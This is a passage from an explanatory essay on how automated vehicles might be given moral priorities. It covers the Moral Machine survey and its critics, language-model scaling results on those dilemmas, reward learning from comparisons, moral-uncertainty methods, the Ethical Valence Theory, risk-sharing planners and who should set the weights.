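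A test also covers only a limited number of situations, and a developer who knows what they are can train for them. California has set Waymo a narrow test. Before its vehicles may return to the state's motorways, the company must show that they can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). CBS News reports that Waymo had already taken corrective action after the incidents in May. On 5 November, three of its cars still drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame.

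## Whether moral priorities can be learned from people's answers

Somebody has to supply an automated vehicle's moral priorities, whether by ranking the rules in a rulebook or by agreeing on what counts as reasonable in a test of common sense. A moral priority is the weight that one moral consideration, or one person's claim, has against another when the vehicle can't satisfy both. Developers could choose these weights themselves, or they could ask a large number of people and have software learn the weights from the answers. Asking people would at least protect developers from the charge of imposing their own morals on everyone else.

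### Forty million decisions

The largest attempt to ask people is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide who should be spared in trolley-style crashes. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues put the number of people at over 2.3 million, an average of about 17 decisions each.

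A visitor sees a driverless car whose brakes have failed. In one example, if the car stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. The visitor clicks on the outcome he or she prefers and moves on to the next crash. The visitor can't ask for the outcome to be chosen at random.

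Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is random, and the other twelve include two for each of six comparisons: men with women, young with old, fit with unfit, high with low social status, humans with pets, and larger with smaller groups. In every dilemma, the website also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas. Varying all the factors at once lets the researchers separate their effects. If the children had always crossed legally and the old people never had, nobody could tell whether visitors were sparing people for being young or for obeying the law.

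### How to measure a priority

Awad and colleagues summarise each factor with a number called the average marginal component effect. For age, it is the probability that people spare a group when it is young, minus the probability that they spare it when it is old, averaged over everything else that varies:

effect of youth = P(spared if young) − P(spared if old)

Here is an invented example with two dilemmas, each answered by 100 people.

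| Dilemma | Spared the young group | Spared the old group |
|---|---|---|
| The young cross legally, the old illegally | 90 | 10 |
| The old cross legally, the young illegally | 60 | 40 |

People spared the young group 150 times out of 200 and the old group 50 times, so the effect of youth is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. They spared whoever was crossing legally 90 + 40 = 130 times and whoever was crossing illegally 70 times, so the effect of obeying the law is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. Age has priority over law here, as the second row also shows, because people still spared the young more often when the two conflicted.

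In the real data the effect of youth was 0.49, which means people spared the young about three times in four when every dilemma set a young group against an old one. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were similarly strong. Visitors moderately favoured people crossing legally, and they had weaker but clear preferences for women over men, fit people over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car go straight on were weak.

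The average effect depends on the mix of dilemmas in the survey. If the invented survey had used only its second dilemma, the effect of youth would have been 0.20 instead of 0.50, even though nobody's opinion had changed. The Moral Machine generated its dilemmas at random, and the resulting mix has little in common with what happens on real roads. The effect is also an average over people, so 0.50 could mean that everyone leans towards the young, or that half of people always spare the young while the other half think age is irrelevant and choose at random. A policy of favouring children would meet much more opposition in the second case.

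### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster. Southern respondents also had a stronger preference than others for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and for sparing people who cross legally each had about the same strength in all three clusters.

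Some of the variation is related to countries' institutions. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, presumably because they see more jaywalking. People in countries with a wide gap between rich and poor were more likely to spare high-status characters.

Individual characteristics mattered less. Nearly half a million visitors answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics divided them into groups with opposite preferences. For instance, both men and women preferred to spare women, but the preference was stronger among women.

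Awad and colleagues conclude that the search for a machine ethics people can agree on "is not doomed from the start". That seems fair for the direction of people's preferences, but a vehicle's planner also has to be given their strength. If the planner used the worldwide average as its weight for youth, the vehicle would favour the young more than people in Tokyo want and less than people in Bogotá want.

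The visitors were also not a representative sample of any country's population. They chose to take part, and most of those who gave their details were men and under 30. The website told them exactly who would die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge both the self-selection and the unrealistic certainty, and say policymakers should not treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer.

### What language models have picked up

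A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may have absorbed these priorities without anyone surveying people. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 model configurations between 5,000 and 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas each. The models ranged from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

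Each model's answers give nine component effects, as the human answers do. Takemoto measures how far apart the two sets are by squaring the nine differences, adding them up and taking the square root. A model that missed every human effect by 0.3 would be at a distance of 0.9. Larger models came closer to the human average, according to this relation:

distance ∝ size^(−0.10)

Because the exponent is small, the distance falls slowly as models grow. A model ten times the size has 10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79 times the distance, a cut of about 21 per cent. To halve the distance, the size has to grow by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000, because (2^10)^(−0.10) = ½. The exponent is uncertain by about 0.01 either way, so the factor could be anywhere from 550 to 2,200. Takemoto's fitted line puts a trillion-parameter model at a distance of about 0.7, equivalent to missing each of the nine effects by 0.24.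 If the trend continued, halving that distance would take a quadrillion parameters.

Size also explains only half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50). Models that work through a problem in writing before they answer came closer to the human average. Takemoto estimates that this cuts the distance by about 30 per cent for models with one billion parameters and by about 9 per cent for those with a hundred billion. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, but almost all the models tested came out in 2024 and 2025, so there was little time for a trend to appear.

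Takemoto argues that the models can't have memorised the answers, because there are far too many possible dilemmas. But the Moral Machine's results were in newspapers around the world, and a model trained on a few hundred articles about people preferring to save children could reproduce that preference in dilemmas that weren't in its training data. This would still be descriptive knowledge, since people also know many norms from hearsay, but it would be knowledge of one famous survey.

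Closeness to the worldwide average is an odd target because the average includes people's prejudices. A model that ignored whether a pedestrian was an executive or homeless would score worse than one that copied the public's bias towards executives. The method, which comes from Takemoto's earlier *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), also discards any response that doesn't clearly pick one of the two outcomes, including objections to the question.

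The average also doesn't show who disagrees with whom. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) told models to answer the dilemmas as, for example, a conservative, a very religious person or a Brazilian, and compared the answers with those of real people in each group. Human conservatives and progressives had answered almost alike. GPT-4o, which matched the human average best of the three models, placed the two groups 0.48 apart, and when answering as a progressive it reversed the usual preference for high status. It had apparently learned to associate politics with disagreement and applied that association to dilemmas on which conservatives and progressives hardly differ.

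The other two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, changed their answers even more from persona to persona. All three are old, and newer models may do better. But to predict how a particular neighbourhood will react, a vehicle needs information about how opinion varies, and a model can get steadily closer to the worldwide average without learning this variation.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

A planner can't use a survey result directly. It needs a score for each path, including paths that nobody was asked about. The usual way to get one is to show people two options at a time, ask which is better, and train a reward model, a network that gives each option a number so that the preferred options get higher ones. (A reward is a cost function turned upside down, so higher is better.) The link between the numbers and the answers is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

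P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

r_A and r_B are the rewards of A and B. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88 per cent if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the rewards so that the formula fits the answers as closely as possible.

Suppose that 88 people in 100 would rather the vehicle waited behind the cyclist on the narrow road than squeezed past her, and that the 100 are evenly split between waiting and crossing the line. Waiting and crossing the line then get the same reward, 2 points higher than squeezing past. The formula therefore predicts that 88 per cent would prefer crossing the line to squeezing past, although nobody has asked them to compare those two options.

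This is convenient, but it assumes that everyone's answers reflect a single scale. The even split might come from 100 people who don't care either way, or from 50 cyclists who want the vehicle to wait and 50 drivers who want it to cross. The reward model gives waiting and crossing equal rewards in both cases, so the rewards don't show whether people disagree strongly or don't care.

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied the method to crashes. Their component, the Ethical Decision Head, takes over when braking can't prevent a collision and chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. They wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing. A reward model learned from people's comparisons supplied 70 per cent of the training signal, and basic safety constraints supplied the rest.

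They then marked the component's choices against two moral theories. The first, which they call Kantian, always requires the vehicle to stay on course. A program that ignored the road would get full marks, so they treat this part only as a check that the software works. The second, a utilitarian standard, requires the choice that hits the fewest pedestrians. The component's choices met this standard in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). Swerving left was the right answer in half of the 200 scenarios, so a component that always swerved left would probably have done better. When Mbrice and colleagues removed the human feedback and trained directly on a reward they had designed, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent.

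Mbrice and colleagues conclude that people reward self-sacrifice and dislike redirecting harm, and that the component faithfully learned human ethics as people live it. They took the preferences from only two people, both from a college population, who had never studied ethics. They admit that the finding is about this pair, which leaves little support for their conclusions about people in general.

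The finding is weak even as a claim about two people. The trained component sometimes swerved right but never left. A dislike of redirecting harm should count equally against both, so something else must have gone wrong. Mbrice and colleagues also say that the reward model overfitted to noise in the preferences, which makes it unlikely that the component learned them faithfully. The 42.5 per cent figure measures agreement with a utilitarian rule that the two raters had never endorsed. A test of whether the component learned what the raters taught it would have to hold back some of their comparisons from training and check whether it predicted them.

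The experiment illustrates that developers must choose whether a vehicle should follow a particular moral theory or people's judgments. If they choose a theory, they should program it, because learning from people's comparisons will make the vehicle depart from it. Following people's judgments requires comparisons from many more than two people.

### The option that was missing

If a developer collects enough good answers and a model learns them perfectly, the vehicle will know how people answer that kind of question, but their answers may differ from the norms they hold.

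Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the Moral Machine had created some of the preferences it reported, because it did not let visitors answer that a car should ignore whether someone is a man or a woman. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Half had to choose whether cars should save men or women, and 87.7 per cent of them chose women. The other half could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9 per cent did. The pattern was similar for age, fitness and status.

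Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object to the wording of Bigman and Gray's answer options. The first two options mentioned killing someone, whereas the third mentioned only treating lives equally. It could just as accurately have said that the car should kill children and old people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection and run a second study in which the third option mentioned killing. Most people still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent). But support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, and on law-breaking a small majority (53.1 per cent) now wanted to spare people who obeyed the law.

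Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors who wanted equality could have expressed it by ignoring age in all their choices. If millions had done so, age would have come out at the bottom of the list, but it came out near the top. They also report previously unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set after their 13 decisions, one for each factor, with equal treatment in the middle. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, equality was the most common setting for women against men, for fitness and for social status, even though the same people's decisions had favoured high status. It wasn't the most common setting for age, the number of lives, humans against pets or crossing legally.

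The sliders provide good but flawed evidence. Each one started at an estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices they had just made under the old rules, and people tend to leave a slider near where they find it. Visitors may also have been in an unusual frame of mind after spending ten minutes choosing between the lives of young children and older people.

Still, the two camps agree about more than the exchange suggests. Under both methods, people wanted a vehicle to save more lives rather than fewer, and most wanted it to ignore gender, fitness and status when they could say so. The results differ on age, with about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanting equal treatment of children and the elderly, while the slider users leaned towards the young. A developer can't settle that by collecting more answers of either kind, because the result depends on the kind of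 question. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age in its 2017 report.

*Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (2023) describes a survey in which people preferred the vehicle to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this led to the best outcome. Visitors to the Moral Machine couldn't choose this option either, because its cars have no brakes.

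### Answers, conduct and purchases

People's answers also depend on where they imagine themselves. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) considered cases where a vehicle must either run over pedestrians or sacrifice its own passenger. According to Mbrice and colleagues' summary of the paper, people favour saving the greater number in the abstract but resist it when they or their families would be harmed, as could happen in a car they bought.

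*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) reports four experiments in which participants answered as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Their role strongly affected what they wanted the vehicle to do, and they tended to protect themselves even when more people would die as a result. This tendency weakened as the number of lives at stake grew. In the Moral Machine, everyone answers as an observer, so its results may underestimate how angry the people in the road or in the car will be.

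The abstract answers may still be sincere. Awad and colleagues, three of whom wrote the earlier paper, say that it found no strong effect on people's moral preferences when the possible victims were relatives. The two descriptions of the paper are compatible if people keep the same view of what is right but don't want to make the sacrifice themselves. Similarly, most people who think taxes should be higher don't send the government extra money. If this explanation is right, purchases, like traffic recordings, are a worse guide to norms than surveys. A manufacturer should look at purchases if it only wants to predict sales, but it should still ask people if it wants to know what they approve of.

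Awad and colleagues give a simpler defence of using hypothetical choices. Nobody could yet buy a vehicle with a choice of crash ethics, so anyone who wanted evidence before such vehicles arrived had no real choices to measure. Robotaxis have since arrived, but passengers still can't choose whom the car would hit in a crash.

### When the majority is wrong

Even if the questions were perfect and the answers sincere, the majority could still be wrong. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might well have shown a racial bias, and nobody would have proposed building that bias into cars.

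In a milder case from the Moral Machine's own results, people in more unequal countries place more weight on saving high-status characters. Vehicles that learned their priorities from local answers would protect the poor least in the places where they are already worst off, and a flawless model of local opinion would make this problem worse.

The usual defence of these studies is that nobody intends to copy the answers into a vehicle. *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019), which compares virtual reality with written surveys, says that such studies inform the debate, show where people's intuitions conflict with moral theories and regulations, and supply first numerical values for formal models, but aren't a blueprint. Awad and colleagues likewise say that policymakers needn't follow public opinion on age, but should know that they will have to explain themselves when a vehicle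 kills a child to save an adult, and that people who dislike a vehicle's ethics may refuse to use it or to tolerate it on the road.

That is a good reason to run surveys. If automated vehicles turn out to be safer than human drivers, public rejection of them will lead to avoidable deaths, so even a developer who doesn't treat public opinion as a moral authority needs to know what it is. But this defence only supports using the answers to predict a backlash, not to decide what is right.

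Some researchers do take the further step that the critics attack. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) treats turning the Moral Machine's scenarios into comparative costs as the first step towards a model that can make such decisions ethically. Awad and colleagues themselves end by hoping that a community will decide what is right and then ensure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

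A compromise, which *Goodness behind a wheel* calls a "hybrid" methodology, combines ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement. Experts might keep the public's preference for saving more lives and discard its preference for saving executives. This is sensible, and roughly what the German commission did. But the experts need a reason to keep one preference and discard the other, and the survey can't provide it because it records both in the same way. They could appeal to one moral theory or divide their confidence among several. Either way, they use the public's answers as evidence, and the priorities come partly from moral theory.

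### Learning from driving instead

None of the nine factors concerns how long to wait behind a cyclist. A developer who wants priorities for ordinary traffic could ask people to compare clips of ordinary driving, but recordings of what drivers do are much cheaper, and developers already have them. Using those recordings brings back the three difficulties Reed and colleagues raise: crashes are rare, the recordings don't show drivers' reasons, and the vehicle can't explain its actions.

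Surveys avoid the first difficulty, since a website can generate 26 million hypothetical crashes without hurting anyone, but they are less realistic. A developer can also simulate rare situations, but simulated drivers behave only as well as someone programmed them to, so a person still has to say what the right response would have been.

The second difficulty is that neither surveys nor recordings show people's reasons. The 88 people who would rather the vehicle waited may be thinking of the cyclist's safety, the law or their own nerves. On an empty road with a wide verge, these reasons would lead to different choices. Language models have an advantage because much of their training text consists of people arguing about their reasons, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a model can still be wrong about which people hold which view.

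The third difficulty Reed and colleagues raise is partly legal. In many legal systems, an injured cyclist has to prove that somebody was negligent and that the negligence caused her injuries. A person accused of a driving offence may deny doing the act or intending it. If a trained network was driving, the court may have a complete record of what the vehicle did but no explanation of why it did it.

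Many driving networks produce only a path or a steering command, but some also produce text. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, generates short written reasoning along with its planned path. On the narrow road, such a model might produce text saying that it is staying back because a car is coming and the gap is too small. Some learned driving systems can therefore explain their driving, at least partly.

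The explanation may not be true. A network that learned to drive from recordings and learned to write reasons from people's descriptions of them could produce a sensible path and a sensible explanation that have little to do with each other. It might stay back because most drivers in its recordings did so on roads with a solid line, and mention the oncoming car because people usually do. Takemoto's results offer some reassurance, since models that reason in writing gave measurably different answers from models that don't, so the writing sometimes affects the answer. But that is an average over thousands of answers to written questions, and a court would want to know whether the explanation was true of one particular path.

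Human drivers also give false accounts of why they did things, often without knowing it, and courts are able to deal with this. Investigators could test a vehicle's explanation more thoroughly than a person's if the developer kept the recording and the exact software version. They could rerun the scene without the oncoming car. If the vehicle still stays behind the cyclist and still gives the oncoming car as the reason, its explanation was false.

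## How a vehicle can weigh people's claims when priorities are disputed

A rerun of the scene may show that the vehicle did stay behind the cyclist because of the oncoming car. The drivers in the queue can accept this and still complain that the vehicle was too cautious. They object to how much weight it gave a small risk, and a rerun cannot show whether that weight was right.

### Doubt and disagreement

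The planner may lack an accurate speed for the oncoming car, and a better sensor would help. But its developer could know every fact about the road and still be unsure whether the vehicle may put the oncoming driver at a small risk so that ten people get home sooner. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, which *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) distinguishes from uncertainty about descriptive facts. For instance, nobody has established whether an act is right because of its results, as utilitarians think, or because it respects certain duties.

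A cyclist and the driver behind her may disagree about whose claim should take priority even though both are certain of their answers. More facts may not resolve their disagreement, and more thought may not either, since philosophers have argued about such questions for centuries.

If a developer is unsure which moral theory is right, programming the one she finds most plausible has two problems, which Bogosian raised in 2017 and *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* summarises. First, engineers, policymakers and philosophers who disagree about morality find it hard to work together. Second, if many theories compete, a decision based on any one of them is statistically unlikely to be right.

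### Hedging between moral theories

Bhargava and Kim brought moral uncertainty into the discussion of automated vehicles in a 2017 chapter. The usual proposal for dealing with it is to treat the choice like a bet. The developer states how confident she is in each theory and how good each path is according to that theory, then multiplies and adds:

expected moral value of a path = sum over theories of (confidence in the theory × value of the path on that theory)

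*Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by William MacAskill and colleagues, has a chapter on this rule under the name "maximizing expected choiceworthiness".

Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer is 70 per cent confident that the right path is the one with the greatest benefits minus harms. She gives the other 30 per cent to a stricter view, that nobody may endanger a stranger just to save time.

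| Path | Best total (70%) | No danger to save time (30%) | Expected moral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 2 | −20 | −4.6 |

The vehicle waits, even though the developer thinks crossing is probably right, because crossing would seriously wrong the oncoming driver if she is mistaken, while waiting unnecessarily would delay a few people by a few minutes.

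The stricter view holds that crossing is wrong, but it doesn't determine how many saved minutes the wrong is equal to, so it gives no basis for the −20. If the developer writes −2 instead, the expected value of crossing becomes (0.7 × 2) − (0.3 × 2) = 0.8, and the vehicle crosses. The choice flips at about −4.7, even though neither theory's ranking of the two paths has changed and the developer is exactly as confident in each theory as before. Celsius can be converted to Fahrenheit because both scales measure the same boiling water. Philosophers have proposed similar shared reference points for the two theories, but disagree about them.

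She could avoid the conversion by ranking the paths under each theory and counting each ranking as a vote, weighted by her confidence in that theory. Crossing then wins by 70 to 30, but the possibility that it is a grave wrong, which was her reason for hedging, no longer affects the choice.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that uses ethical theories chosen by the people who must approve the system, such as its owners, its regulators and those it affects. They may also rank the theories, with ties allowed. A strict ranking needs no common scale for comparing theories, but, as with a strict rulebook, whatever ranks first tends to decide everything.

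The planner handles uncertain outcomes with a procedure called hypothetical retrospection. For each way a decision could turn out, it checks whether the decision would be acceptable in hindsight, given what was known at the time. It then picks the action least open to objection. The procedure comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who, according to *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), doubts that a single number can easily or accurately measure how good an outcome is. For example, if ten thousand people each get home a second earlier, they save nearly three hours in total, but it is far from obvious that this could make up for one broken leg.

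On the narrow road, the procedure favours waiting. If the vehicle crosses and hits the oncoming car, the injured driver can object that it risked his life to save other people time. If it waits, the strongest objection is from someone who was delayed. But almost every journey could end in a terrible crash, so the procedure also needs some way of discounting very unlikely outcomes, or it would rule out almost all driving.

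These methods are for people who are unsure which view is right, and they don't transfer easily to people who disagree. If 70 per cent of the public preferred the best total and 30 per cent held the stricter view, a developer who put those shares into the formula as probabilities would be treating the first view as 70 per cent likely to be true just because 70 per cent of people hold it. The other 30 per cent may also include most of the cyclists.

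### The Ethical Valence Theory

In the Ethical Valence Theory that Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) present in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, every road user has a claim on the vehicle, which is a moral reason for it to treat them in a certain way. The more a person stands to lose, the stronger their claim. Evans and colleagues offer a procedure that can work with several moral positions, without saying which is correct.

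The software checks each available action against the duties not to endanger the passengers, not to endanger other road users, and to obey the traffic rules. It switches from the ordinary planner to ethical deliberation only in a dilemma, when every action would break at least one of these duties.

The software then works out each person's claim from the injury he or she could expect. It uses the change in speed that a collision would force on that person, multiplied by a factor for vulnerability:

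harm = vulnerability × change in speed

vulnerability = 1 / (1 − probability of severe injury)

The factor is about 1.1 if a collision has a 10 per cent chance of causing a severe injury, and 2 if the chance is 50 per cent. The model assumes that a pedestrian who is hit takes on the car's full speed, and that a car that hits a wall loses all its speed. Because steering is imprecise, the software also averages the harm over the positions each action might lead to. In the worked examples, an action usually has an 80 per cent chance of going as planned and otherwise takes the vehicle to a neighbouring position.

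The harm counts as severe when the change in speed exceeds 6.94 metres per second (25 km/h) for a pedestrian, 7.78 (28 km/h) for people in a car that crashes head-on, or 5.56 (20 km/h) for people in a car struck on the driver's side. The two car thresholds are roughly the changes in speed at which one occupant in ten suffers a serious injury. The pedestrian threshold uses a stricter definition.

Next, the software gives each person a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect them. In an example that Evans and colleagues based partly on the Moral Machine's results, pedestrians up to 18 come first, followed by pedestrians over 65, young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers.

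Finally, a moral profile combines claims and valences. Evans and colleagues describe two:

- The "risk-averse altruist" protects the road user with the highest valence, as long as the danger to the vehicle's own passenger isn't severe.
- The "threshold egoist" protects the passenger, as long as the danger to someone with a higher valence isn't severe.

Suppose the vehicle must hit either a pedestrian or a barrier, and the pedestrian has the higher valence. The speeds in the first two rows are invented. The third row comes from a simulation by Evans and colleagues, in which the vehicle could also hit another car but didn't under either profile.

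| Speed change for the pedestrian | Speed change for the passenger at the barrier or wall | Risk-averse altruist hits | Threshold egoist hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s (severe) | 7 m/s (not severe) | Barrier | Barrier |
| 6 m/s (not severe) | 7 m/s (not severe) | Barrier | Pedestrian |
| 14.1 m/s (severe) | 14.2 m/s (severe) | Pedestrian | Wall |

In the first case, both profiles lead to hitting the barrier. The altruist accepts this because it won't severely injure the passenger, and the egoist accepts it because the alternative would severely injure the pedestrian. In the second case nobody faces severe harm, so the altruist protects the pedestrian and the egoist protects the passenger.

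In the third case everyone faces severe harm, and the profiles swap behaviour. Under the altruist profile the car runs over the pedestrian, who is a child, and under the egoist profile it drives its passengers into the wall. This follows from the definitions, since each profile stops protecting the side it normally favours once the danger to the other side becomes severe. But a buyer who chose "altruist" from a menu would probably be horrified to learn that the car would run over a child at 50 km/h.

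The thresholds also make the choice change abruptly. Suppose hitting the pedestrian would mean a speed change of 12 m/s. The altruist hits the barrier if that means a speed change of 7.7 m/s for the passenger, but hits the pedestrian if it means 7.8 m/s. The passenger's danger is practically the same in both cases, and the pedestrian's is far greater. A designer could smooth out the change by comparing the two harms directly, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that countless compromises of this kind are possible.

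One reason to treat the passenger differently from everyone else is that she may see the vehicle as acting on her behalf, much as she would expect a friend driving her to look after her. This reason is more convincing for a family car than for a robotaxi, which acts for a company and carries one stranger after another.

Their treatment of numbers is harder to defend. They borrow from contractualism, roughly the view that acceptable principles are those nobody could reasonably reject, and conclude that the vehicle shouldn't add different people's claims together. But they give a higher valence to a group with more high-ranking members, so numbers still count through the valences even though the theory excludes them from the claims.

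The theory also doesn't apply to the narrow road. Waiting behind the cyclist endangers nobody and breaks no rule, so the vehicle isn't in a dilemma, and the ordinary planner determines how long it waits.

### Sharing out risk in ordinary driving

In ordinary driving, a vehicle divides small risks among road users by how close it drives to each one. Krügel and Uhl asked a sample of Germans how it should do this. Each participant saw one picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and could slide the car left or right in 99 steps. Moving it closer to either road user made a collision with that one more likely. The middle position had the lowest overall risk, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

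People put the vehicle almost exactly in the middle when the two neighbouring cars had one occupant each, and moved it towards the emptier car when one had more occupants. With five people on one side and one on the other, the fitted position was eight or nine steps closer to the emptier car than it was with equal numbers. People accepted a slightly higher chance of a crash to make it less deadly.

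Participants who imagined themselves inside the vehicle chose much the same positions as those who didn't. That is surprising, because in surveys about certain death people tend to protect themselves. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain death, just as someone may run into a burning building for a child if she thinks she'll probably get out.

Cyclists received a little more room than a car with one occupant, though the difference was only clear when the car on the other side held four or five people. Krügel and Uhl think the extra room could be justified because cyclists impose less risk on everyone else. It can't reflect cyclists' greater vulnerability, since every crash in the experiment was equally fatal.

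Of 4,104 people who started, only 1,807 answered both comprehension questions correctly and took part. The sample was meant to be representative of Germany, but the people who remained may not be. Krügel and Uhl suggest that an algorithm trained on such answers could reflect a consensus about which risks are acceptable, but people can disagree with the average answer. The woman driving alone in the car on the right may never have agreed that vehicles should pass closer to her because she has no passengers.

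A planner can distribute risk without a survey if its designers choose the principles themselves. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp published such a planner in 2023. Its cost function combines several ethical considerations, including the total risk to everyone and the risk to whoever is worst off. Those two could conflict on the narrow road. Suppose the law lets drivers cross the line to pass a slow cyclist, and the vehicle has decided to pass. Giving her more room takes it further into the oncoming lane. The risks in this example are invented. Each person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity for them.

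| Gap left for the cyclist | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Passenger | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 1.5 m | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 m | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

A planner that minimises the total leaves 1.5 metres. One that protects the worst-off person leaves 2 metres, at the oncoming driver's expense. A designer who cares about both could use this formula:

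cost = total risk + k × highest risk

The vehicle then leaves 1.5 metres if k is below 3 and 2 metres if k is above 3. Separating the columns shows who bears the risk, which the single "danger" score in this example's first table hid, but it doesn't show what k should be. The formula also treats the passenger and the oncoming driver alike, although, of the two, only the passenger gains from the pass.

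Critics of Geisslinger and colleagues made a similar complaint. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) reports that these critics found it unclear how designers of such planners select ethical principles and resolve conflicts between them, and how the results fit the law and society's expectations.

### Scoring a path by each party's reasons

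Suryana and colleagues try to make these choices visible. They list the people with a stake in the vehicle's conduct, write down what each of them cares about, and score every path by how well it answers those reasons. In simplified form:

score of a path = balance × sum over parties of (weight of the party × how well the path answers that party's reasons)

The weights add up to 1, and each party's satisfaction runs from 0 to 1. The balance factor is 1 when all parties have equal weight and 0 when any party has none. Suryana and colleagues intend it to stop designers from leaving anyone out.

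Their test case resembles the narrow road example. They adapted it from an incident in which Tesla's driving software stayed behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal, and a human driver overtook anyway. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h and there is no oncoming traffic. A policymaker wants the vehicle to stay in its lane, a driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants room and doesn't want a car behind her for long. When the current path's score drops below 0.7, the system generates four new ones: stay behind, or overtake with a small, medium or large gap.

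With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Giving the policymaker more weight made staying behind the best path, while giving the cyclist more weight favoured the large-gap overtake. At some weightings, a small change was enough to switch the choice.

Equal consideration for everybody produces the closest pass, which should worry a cyclist. This is probably because of how the formula measures her safety. If distances are in metres and times in seconds, a car that is one metre closer than she wants lowers her satisfaction at that moment to e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. A car that follows her closely for five seconds longer than she can tolerate lowers it to e^(−1), or about 0.37. The score then averages these moments over the whole path, so one second at 0.82 in an otherwise perfect twenty seconds lowers her score by less than 1 per cent. Giving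 her an equal say doesn't help much if someone else has described her wishes wrongly. A score based on her worst moment, with a steeper penalty for closeness, could rank the wide pass first without any change in the weights.

The balance factor does little to protect the cyclist either. It depends only on the weights, so for any given set of weights it multiplies every path's score by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. If a designer gives the cyclist a weight of 1 per cent, the factor lowers every path's score but doesn't change which path the vehicle chooses. The factor affects the choice only if her weight is exactly zero, because every path then scores zero.

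The method is more useful for inspection. A regulator could take a path that a vehicle has chosen and work backwards to the weights that would justify it, without seeing the manufacturer's code. If the path can be justified only by giving the cyclist almost no weight, the manufacturer needs to explain why. Suryana and colleagues don't claim to know the right weights, and they leave how to set them to future work.

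### Who may set the weights

If nobody else decides how much weight each person's claim gets, the manufacturer does. Reed and colleagues say that developers they spoke to would rather have clear guidance than make these decisions alone. Manufacturers also have a financial interest in favouring passengers, who pay them, over passing cyclists.

Contissa and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the person in the vehicle should decide, using an "ethical knob" with altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings, each with its own insurance terms. Reed and colleagues reject this. A passenger who chose the egoistic setting might have to live with the death of a pedestrian whom another setting would have spared. Manufacturers would still have to decide what each setting does, and the two profiles in the Ethical Valence Theory show that a label may reveal little about how a vehicle will act. The pedestrian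 would also have no say in the setting.

Reed and colleagues want legislators to set the weights in an ethical goal function, their proposed formula for scoring conduct. Public bodies would consult citizens, test draft functions in simulation, and enact one. Each country could have its own, and a vehicle would switch functions at the border. Manufacturers could still offer a sportier or gentler ride within the function's limits, but owners couldn't alter the function. If vehicles behaved in ways the public found unacceptable, legislators could revise the function.

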